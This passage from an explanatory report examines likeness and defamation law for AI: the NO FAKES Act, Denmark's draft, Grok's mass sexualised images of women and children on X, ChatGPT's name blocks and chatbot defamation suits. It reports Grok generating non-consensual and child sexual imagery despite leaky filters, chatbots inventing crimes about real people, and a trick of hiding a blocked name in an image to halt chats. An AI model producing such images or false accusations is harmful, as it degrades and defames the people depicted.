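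These limits are weaker than they look because a work made under a licence could stay in use after the licence expired, as long as the use followed the licence's terms. An actor who licensed a replica for one film could not have the film withdrawn ten years later.

After death, the right would pass to heirs by will or, if there is no will, under the ordinary inheritance rules. It would last ten years, whether or not the person ever made money from their fame. The owner could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office and showing "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the previous two years. The committee made renewal much easier for entertainers by adding that a commercially available, recognisable recording or film is enough.

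The right would also cover people who died before the bill became law. If the person died at least ten years earlier, the owner of the right would have to register within 90 days after the law took effect and show recent public use. The bill does not consider where the person lived, so whoever now owns Marilyn Monroe's rights could probably register on the basis of her films and control realistic replicas until 2032, regardless of where her executor told the tax authorities she had lived.

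This renewal rule fits badly with the Georgia decision in the King case, which protected people who had refused to profit from their fame. A family that found any commercial use of a dead parent distasteful would lose the right after ten years, though it could keep the right for 70 by selling T-shirts.

### Platforms and tools

For platforms, the bill sets up a notice system like the one for copyright. The person replicated or their representative sends the platform's registered agent a signed notice identifying the replica and its location. To keep its protection from liability, the platform must remove the replica as soon as is technically and practically feasible. Sites built mainly around users' uploads must also block later uploads that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", a code computed from the file.

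This would help against people who keep reposting the same clip, but the duty covers only copies uploaded after the platform processes the notice. The neighbour would have to find and report any copies already online. The platform also chooses the matching method, and a cropped or altered copy might not match.

Whoever posted the replica could object with a counter-notice explaining why the post was lawful and agreeing to be sued in federal court. They would have to sign it by hand in front of a notary, while the person complaining would need only an electronic signature. The platform could then restore the post after 14 days unless the person complaining had sued, but it would not have to.

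The rules for makers of tools matter most to refusal policies. A company would be liable for a product if one of these was true:

- Its primary design purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people.
- It has little other commercial use.
- The company markets it for that purpose.

Any other tool would be exempt, even if users made unauthorised replicas with it. An app sold as a way to make one named singer say anything would be illegal, but ChatGPT's image generator would be exempt. An app that swaps any face the user uploads would probably be exempt too, because its maker has no identified person in mind, even though people who want to humiliate a neighbour are likely to use that kind of app.

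This exemption makes it easier to understand why OpenAI endorsed the bill in its joint statement with Bryan Cranston. If Sora still existed, its public feed would probably have to follow the notice rules, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to block Cranston's face in the first place. The right is formally opt-in, since nobody may publish a replica without permission, but it would work as an opt-out for the platforms that host replicas, because they could wait for a complaint.

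### Damages

A successful plaintiff would receive either the minimum amounts below or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever was greater:

| Defendant | Publishing or hosting a replica | Distributing a banned tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 |
| Platform that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |
| Platform that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 |
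| Other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |

Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. A losing defendant would also pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but a losing plaintiff would pay the defendant's only if they sued in bad faith. These terms are much better for someone who isn't famous than California's, which set minimum damages of $750 and make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

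### The exceptions

The bill would allow a replica in a genuine news, public affairs or sports report if the replica is relevant to the subject. It would also allow one in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even a partly fictional one, unless the work gives the false impression of being an authentic recording. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses would be exempt too. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas, which other laws also cover.

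Labelling a video as AI-generated would not in itself be a defence, but the label might help a documentary maker show that the film did not mislead anyone.

The satire exception is harder to apply. It requires the use to be "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". A realistic clip of a senator driving drunk, posted after the senator voted against stricter drink-driving laws, would presumably qualify, but a similar clip of a film star with no connection to the issue might not. The bill does not specify how much commentary a joke must contain, and a platform employee would usually have to decide before a court did.

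### Four people

Under the NO FAKES Act, a film star would gain a federal claim over realistic fakes of her that nobody used to sell anything, which is where state publicity law is often weakest. Her agency could send notices continually on her behalf, so she would have to do very little herself. But she could not use the bill to make an image generator stop generating images of her, and would still depend on the developer's opt-out form, if it has one.

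**The neighbour** would gain more formal legal protection, since many state laws give her little or none against a joke posted for free. If she found the picture, she could start by sending a notice without hiring a lawyer, and most platforms would probably take the picture down. If the poster was anonymous, she could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify them.

Going further would be difficult, because she would have to sue in federal court and prove that the poster knew the picture was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided knowing. The prospect of recovering fees might attract a lawyer, unless the poster had no money. Sending the notice would also be risky, because anyone who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith before complaining could owe at least $25,000, five times the minimum she could win from an individual. She might tick the box without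 checking for satire, which a talent agency's lawyers would know to do.

**A dead singer with an estate** would be well protected. Michael Jackson died in 2009, so his estate would have to register within the 90 days, but because his recordings are still on sale, it could keep renewing the right until 2079. His record company might also be able to sue, because the bill gives that power to companies with exclusive contracts or licences for a recording artist's work. Relatives who do not control the right would have no say, as under OpenAI's rule for Sora.

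For **a dead person without an estate**, the right would often go unused. If a minor television actor died without close relatives, it would pass to whoever inherits under state law, perhaps a distant cousin who has never heard of it. The cousin might need court papers to prove ownership before suing. The actor's friends could not complain on his behalf, and without a valid notice a platform could leave a digital replica of him up. The cousin could renew the right after ten years if the actor's old programmes were still on sale. The grandchildren of a woman who never appeared in public would have to use her likeness commercially to keep the protection.

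The star and the singer's estate would therefore have the most usable claims. The neighbour would have a decent way to get a picture removed but would find it fairly hard to get compensation.

### The dispute over the bill

Chris Coons, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, argues that every American should decide how their voice and likeness are used, Roll Call reports. Bryan Lourd, who runs Creative Artists Agency, made a similar case in the *New York Times* in November. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that he wants to extend the principles of copyright and licensing to AI replicas, for everyday creators as well as performers. More than 16,000 people signed an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the bill.

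The comparison with copyright suits Lourd's clients, who want to be paid for some replicas and to stop others. It suits the neighbour less well, because she has nothing to license. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raises a similar objection in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), arguing that the bill adds a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms.

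Supporters point out that defining the new right as intellectual property lets people hold platforms responsible. Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, makes an exception for intellectual property, while an ordinary privacy claim against a platform would usually fail. But Congress could also write an exception for privacy claims, so this argument does not show that a right designed for licensing is the best way to protect people who will never license anything.

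The more serious dispute is about lawful speech. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much and that its counter-notice system is unworkable. Cruz worried about satire from sites like *The Onion* and about AI images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and presented it as a tool against online scams. According to her office's summary, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version added the counter-notice procedure to protect speech.

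The bill's text supports Bos's argument about incentives. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages if a court disagrees. A platform that accepts the video is a replica but reasonably believes it is satire has no similar protection. It loses almost nothing by removing the video, so a cautious platform will remove it. The $25,000 penalty for careless notices should deter some abuse, but a satirist would have to visit a notary to get the video back and then sue to collect the penalty. Congress could fix much of this by extending the reasonable-belief rule to the exceptions and accepting electronic signatures from both sides.

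Bos also complained that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. It would preserve state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, even though Blackburn says America needs "one set of rules for AI". This would be inconvenient for platforms, but people in states with stronger laws would keep their protection.

Some large platforms support the bill anyway, including YouTube and TikTok. S&P Global (2026) describes its supporters as a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The RIAA, the record companies' trade body, calls the bill "a measured, vetted approach" that would reduce costly litigation (*Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*). Its members would also gain their own power to sue, and platforms would get a known procedure for avoiding liability. The bill does protect private people, but the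 organised groups behind it mostly have other interests. That may be why its clauses on recordings are much more detailed than anything about a person with no lawyer.

### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's Ministry of Culture proposed a simpler right in July 2025, in a draft amendment to the Copyright Act. It would let anyone, famous or not, object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. A separate clause would protect performers against imitations of their performances. The ministry planned for the changes to take effect on 31 March 2026. This comparison uses the 2025 draft because parliament may have amended or delayed the changes since.

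The Danish protection would last 50 years after death for everyone. Someone who never made money from their likeness would have the same term as a pop star, and their family would not need to use the likeness commercially to keep the protection. That is fairer than the American renewal rule if the purpose is to protect dignity. It would also let families control digital replicas for decades, including replicas of politicians whose actions they would prefer people to forget.

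The Danish draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of power or society, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. A fake video of a minister announcing a bank closure could be unlawful even if its maker called it a joke. The American bill has no equivalent clause and leaves courts to decide whether such a video was "bona fide" satire. The Danish wording specifies what harm would rule out a satire defence, although a platform would still have to guess how many viewers might believe the joke.

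## Grok's sexualised images of private people

The NO FAKES Act and the Danish draft mostly concern what happens after somebody uploads a fake. At the end of 2025, Grok was both making fakes and publishing them. Its developer, xAI, also owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could ask that account to alter a woman's photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly.

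### What Grok posted

Shortly before 29 December, Elon Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any image posted there with one click. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users wanted Grok to undress women or children, put them in bikinis or show them in sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, while others seemed to be ordinary X users.

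The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3.0 million images. In 101 of the sampled images the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to an estimated 23,338 images.

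By the usual formula for a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 31,000 either way for the total and about 4,500 for children, so the real figure for children probably lies between 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes by the classifier could cause a larger error. Its F1 score was 95%, much better than that of the detector in the Sony study, but a classifier would score roughly the same if it found 98% of the real cases and 8% of the images it flagged were false positives. The true total would then be about 180,000 below the estimate.

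The definition of a sexualised image is a bigger problem than either. It covers any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, so it would include Musk's picture of himself. The researchers did not have the prompts or the original photographs, and say they could not assess consent. Some of the three million images must show invented people, or users who edited pictures of themselves. The figure measures how much sexualised material Grok produced, and the number of victims is unknown.

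Other counts used different definitions and dates but found the same general pattern. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people looked like women. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

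### xAI's rules and what the product did

xAI's acceptable use policy had forbidden users to depict people's likenesses in a pornographic manner, or to sexualise children, since January 2025. A picture of a colleague in a bikini may not count as pornographic, so the written rule was already narrower than the harm. Grok did not reliably enforce even that. Internal documents suggest that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out.

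The companies' first response was to blame users. Anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the "same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, X announced in early January. Reporters who asked about the pictures received the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. Restrictions followed in two steps:

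| Date in 2026 | New restriction on X | Users affected | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | No image creation without a paid subscription | Non-subscribers | All |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Everyone | All |
| 14 January | No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | Everyone | Only where such images are illegal |

xAI's reason for the paywall was that it would make abusers easier to hold accountable. That is plausible, since a payment card identifies someone better than an anonymous account does. But it also meant that for about six days X was charging for a service that included undressing strangers.

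The two rules of 14 January protected different people. Edited photographs were the main threat to private people, and the ban on editing them applied worldwide. Grok could still generate sexualised images of famous women from text in countries without a suitable law. This is one of the few cases where a developer's written rule favoured people who are not famous.

In practice the rule leaked. On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the block was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website at all. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media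 watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, relays. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

Removing the existing pictures was slow too. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

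By late November 2026, X was describing a simpler rule that Grok should refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. The rule applies regardless of consent, which is probably wise because a filter cannot check whether someone has consented.

### Why publicity law helped so little

The right of publicity offered most of these women very little help, because the users who requested the pictures were generally not advertising or selling anything. Some states also require that the person's identity have commercial value. Tennessee's law is an exception, as it can cover free publication. A claim against xAI might be slightly stronger, since X sold subscriptions that included the image tool, but the Lovo ruling left open whether the developer or only the user exploits the likeness.

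The private people whose photographs Grok altered also had nobody to negotiate for them. Bryan Cranston had a union and a talent agency when Sora copied him, and Martin Luther King Jr. had an estate. Women whose holiday photographs Grok had altered could reply to the posts, and some did, including one who wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January.

Grok also made sexualised images of famous women, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that such images of celebrities were still available in June. But famous women had better access to lawyers and journalists afterwards than private people did.

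### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic computer-generated one. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

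The Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. To make a request, the person shown must identify the image, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and sign. She does not need to be famous, own the copyright or hire a lawyer. For the neighbour, this procedure is much better than anything in publicity law.

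The Take It Down Act's duty to remove reported images within 48 hours came too late for the women on X, because Congress had given platforms a year to prepare and the duty began only on 19 May 2026. It also would not have covered many of the pictures. The Act's definition of an intimate image is limited to nudity and sexual acts, which excludes an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating. The Act deals with publication, so it does not require developers to refuse any request.

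It is also unclear who "publishes" a picture when a user requests it and the company's chatbot posts it under Grok's name. A prosecutor would have an easier case against someone who downloaded the picture and uploaded it again.

### American lawsuits

Child sexual abuse material is illegal under federal law whether or not it is AI-generated, and most of the American lawsuits concern minors. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing; abusers allegedly used school yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* that an abuse survivor alleges Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images, and that Musk denies knowing of "any naked underage images". Several other people say Grok made naked images from childhood photographs of them, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s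 Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*.

In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes allegations that the company misled consumers about the safety of its products and deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. X says it tightened its protections promptly after users found ways around them. The legal theory is rather indirect, because it treats the company's customers as the people it deceived, although the worst harm fell on people in the pictures who may never have used Grok.

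xAI has kept to its view that users are responsible. In July it sued one of them for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material. It also sends tips to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the center has said that more than 90% of them lack the information needed to act on them.

### Regulators in Europe and Asia

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it dropped the part about children's access to pornography for now to concentrate on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator is still gathering evidence and has not made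 a provisional finding. The case remained open in early December.

The European Commission began a similar investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok, and sent the Commission a report, before adding it, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This case was also undecided in early December.

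Data protection law suits private people better than most alternatives, because in Britain and the EU a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whatever its market value. The UK Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers whether the companies used people's data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful altered images. The United States has no comparable general federal law.

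Some governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Blocking a whole chatbot is a crude remedy, but X changed its rules within days, probably in part because it risked losing access to whole countries.

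### A missing rule or an unenforced one?

Vergnolle argues that the EU already had the rules it needed. X had to identify and reduce the risks of its service every year, yet none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If a regulator had challenged those reports, X might have tested the editing feature before launching it. X's conduct supports this reading. It introduced a worldwide block about two weeks after the surge began, so the technology was evidently not the obstacle.

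The dates of the laws support a more mixed answer:

| Rule | What it targets | In force at the start of January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal offence | Publishing | Yes |
| Take It Down Act, 48-hour removal | Hosting | No, from 19 May 2026 |
| UK offence of sharing intimate images | Sharing | Yes |
| UK offence of creating or requesting them | Making | No, from 6 February 2026 |
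| UK Online Safety Act | Spread on platforms | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks on very large platforms | Yes |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Supplying or using the AI system | No, from 2 December 2026 |

Rules against sharing the images mostly existed but nobody enforced them in time, while rules against making such images of adults were mostly missing. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act generally does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user. Ofcom therefore could not act if a man used Grok's website to digitally undress his neighbour and kept the picture to himself. Until 6 February, he would not have been committing the new offence either.

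The EU's new ban fills much of this gap. It prohibits AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems whose suppliers have not taken reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second prohibition matters most for refusal policies because it can cover a general tool like Grok, which the NO FAKES Act would exempt. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. But the ban covers intimate parts and sexual acts, so bikini pictures may escape it, as they escape the American law.

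The ban's effect will still depend on enforcement. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. One day is too early to judge a law, but the sites' safeguards looked weak. Most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to say they had consent. When journalists uploaded a realistic picture of an invented person to ten sites, none rejected it because of its content, and eight began undressing the person without requiring payment.

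Even that test could not show whether the sites would refuse a photograph of a real woman, and using one without her consent would repeat the abuse. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or legally protecting tests that use photographs volunteers have donated for this purpose.

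## ChatGPT's blocked names and false statements about people

False text about a person can harm them as badly as a fake picture. ChatGPT has produced stories about real people committing crimes that never happened. In 2023 OpenAI began handling some of these cases by blocking the chatbot from writing the person's name.

The blocks became widely known in late November 2024, when Reddit users found that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It returned an error message and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect. Only three of the six people are known to have complained:

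| Name | Who he is | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue for defamation |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote about a false story, but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Asked OpenAI to delete his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he says he never asked for a block |
| David Faber | American television presenter | None known |
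| David Mayer | Unclear, as many people have this name | None known |

Hood's case seems to have been the first. As an executive at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, he had reported that the company was bribing foreign officials. ChatGPT's output falsely described him as guilty of the bribery and said he had spent 30 months in jail, alongside accurate names and dates. According to The Courier, OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter, then pointed to a disclaimer about ChatGPT's accuracy. OpenAI later corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when users asked about him.

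Hood says he dropped the case because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, although his lawyer called the outcome a settlement in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024). Wilding (2024) writes that Hood would have struggled to prove that many people had read the false story. OpenAI's changes also reduced the damages he could expect, so blocking a name can be a cheap way to weaken a lawsuit.

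OpenAI would not discuss individual cases. A spokesman said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", and the company said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. Privacy could plausibly explain why OpenAI blocked Scorza's name, but not Zittrain's. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objects that Ars Technica was too confident in tracing the whole list to complaints about false statements. The evidence that such complaints led to the block is good for Hood, fairly good for Turley, and weak for the others.

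OpenAI had unblocked Mayer's name by 3 December 2024. The other five names still stopped ChatGPT from responding then, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has since unblocked them.

### A filter that cannot tell people apart

The filter is a separate program that matches strings of characters and stops the model's answer if it contains a listed name. 404 Media got the same error by asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, which suggests that the filter checks the answer as well as the question.

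Such a filter blocks the name "David Mayer" no matter which person it refers to, so it would block a teacher's class list if one pupil had that name. One possible target was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. He had already suffered from a similar mistake, when he was confused with a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. The historian's family says this disrupted his travel and froze his financial transactions.

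OpenAI would need a filter that uses context, such as a profession or a city, to distinguish people with the same name. That filter would sometimes guess wrong, as the models do. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, mention an aerospace expert whom an AI system confused with a convicted terrorist of the same name.

The filter is also too narrow. It would miss a false story about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" that didn't name Hood. It did not apply to OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build products on its models, so those products could still repeat the story.

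Blocking a name also removes true information. A voter could not use ChatGPT to learn that Hood had exposed the bribery. ChatGPT had generated a false sexual harassment claim against Turley, citing a Washington Post article that never existed. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024), he complains that OpenAI erased him instead of the error. Blocks can also be misused. A prompt engineer showed that writing "David Mayer" faintly in an image of an equation would stop a conversation without the user knowing why.

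OpenAI now has a more flexible procedure. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that anyone, whether or not they use ChatGPT, can ask the company to keep particular information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. They have to provide proof of identity, links to the chats and detailed reasons. A person's public role can count against removal if the information relates to that role, so the procedure as written favours private people, whereas OpenAI offered its image opt-out mainly to public figures.

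The evidence requirement is harder to meet. OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. Someone whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a murderer has no acquittal to show if they were never tried.

### Four complaints

Four people and businesses tried different remedies for false statements by chatbots or AI search tools:

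| Complainant | False claim | Route | Remedy | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, US senator | Sexual assault | Letter to Google's chief executive | Google withdrew the model from a public website | She sent a second letter in November 2025 |
| Mark Walters, radio host | Embezzlement | Defamation suit in Georgia | None | He lost in May 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, private person in Norway | Murder of two of his children | Data protection complaint | No order, but ChatGPT stopped repeating the story | Pending in November 2026 |
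| Wolf River Electric, solar company in Minnesota | A state lawsuit over deceptive sales | Defamation suit | None known | No known ruling on liability |

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-sponsors the NO FAKES Act, complained about Gemma, a Google model intended for developers. According to Android Authority, Gemma had invented an allegation against her and supported it with links to error pages and unrelated articles. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model, but kept it in the API. Blackburn did not have to prove a legal claim to get this response. She had also questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing, which few complainants can do. Even so, her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) accuses the company of failing to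 respond meaningfully to her concerns.

Walters had a weaker defamation case than the seriousness of the accusation suggests. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation, and it falsely said Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl knew ChatGPT made errors, had seen OpenAI's warnings and found out within 90 minutes that the claim was false (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the judge ruled against Walters on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters could not prove the necessary fault, and he had no damages to recover.

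The first ground depends heavily on who reads the answer, since a landlord checking a tenant might believe the same sentence. Binns and Edwards doubt that disclaimers should generally protect developers, because people pay for these products and often don't know that a model wrote what they are reading. Binns found an apparently invented quotation attributed to him on a website that gave no sign of having used AI.

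The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so Holmen did not have to prove that anyone believed the story. The privacy group noyb filed its *Complaint* (2025) for him in March 2025. According to its case page, noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. The Irish regulator now leads the case.

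ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. The false association may still be in the model. AI News reports that in an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the error and could block it only by blocking everything about him.

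Web search does not reliably prevent false statements, as **Wolf River** found. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited several websites for the claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company's complaint alleges that none of those sites reported such a lawsuit. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts and that executives tried Google's correction tools without success before the company sued Google in March 2025. Wolf River can point to lost sales, which makes its case stronger than Walters's. As a company, it has no rights under the GDPR.

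Two publishers in Munich had more success. Google's summaries had linked them to fraudulent schemes, and Google did not correct the claims after a formal warning, ASIS International reports. A German court held Google liable because the summaries were Google's own words, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Google said it would appeal. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that called him a sex offender and allegedly cost him a concert, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). That summary no longer appears, but it was fixed only after the alleged loss.

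### Whom defamation law covers

American public figures who sue for defamation have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Private people generally have to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court explained the difference by saying that public figures can usually answer a falsehood through the media, and that most of them chose public life.

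Actual malice is especially hard to prove against a chatbot's developer, because employees usually haven't seen the false sentence before the user does. Walters also failed this test, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist suing Google over false statements by its AI tools, has got further, as a judge refused to end his case in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational" because it relies on a chatbot allegedly incriminating its own maker.

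An ordinary complaint may be better evidence, because it is harder for a developer to plead ignorance if its product keeps repeating a story after someone has sent proof that it is false. Binns and Edwards describe an English case in which the Court of Appeal accepted that Google could become the publisher of blog posts it hosted automatically, once it had notice of them. This gives developers a legal reason to protect complainants before anyone else.

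**The dead** have no protection under defamation law in England or the United States, and the GDPR covers only living people. If ChatGPT falsely called Holmen's late grandfather a murderer, the family would usually have no claim unless the story also implied something about them. Germany is a partial exception because it protects the memory of the dead against serious disparagement. The block on "David Mayer" was probably an accident, but if OpenAI had meant it for the late historian, it would have gone further than the law required.

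Members of a group can sue for defamation only when readers would understand the statement to be about them in particular. *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952) concerned a book that made sexual allegations about a department store's staff. A federal court in New York let salesmen from a group of 25 sue, but rejected a claim by saleswomen from a group of 382. Wolf River can sue because the summary named it, but a chatbot that called every solar installer in Minnesota a fraud would probably defame none of them, even if they all lost customers.

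### Did complaining help?

These cases only partly support the idea that protection depends on the ability to complain. Hood, Turley and Scorza complained, and OpenAI blocked their names. The same apparently happened with Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner who objected in 2023 that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. But OpenAI also blocked the name of Zittrain, who had not complained, and did not block the name of Walters, who had sued.

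The complainant's power seems to have mattered more than the strength of the legal claim. Blackburn would have to prove actual malice, yet Google withdrew a product from a public website after her letter. Wolf River probably has to meet an easier standard and had already lost customers, but Google's correction tools did not help it. Four cases against two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and withdrawing a developer model from one website was much easier for Google than fixing its search summaries.

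Private people do complain when the procedure is easy. In Europe they can ask search engines to remove certain results for their names, and *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that private individuals submit 84% of the roughly 47,000 web addresses Google is asked to remove each month. OpenAI's removal form might attract a similar share of private individuals if more people knew about it.

They would still have to discover the false statement. Wolf River found out because former customers told it why they had cancelled. An employer who rejects an applicant after asking a chatbot about them has little reason to explain the decision, so the applicant may never learn of the false statement.

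## Hollywood studios v. Midjourney: who protects fictional characters

Film studios can discover misuse more easily than slandered job applicants can, because they can type their characters' names into an image generator and see what it produces. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator, on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros., which owns Superman, Scooby-Doo and Bugs Bunny, filed a similar suit on 4 September. Judge John Kronstadt combined the cases in November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers’ suit v. Midjourney* (2025).

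### What the studios allege

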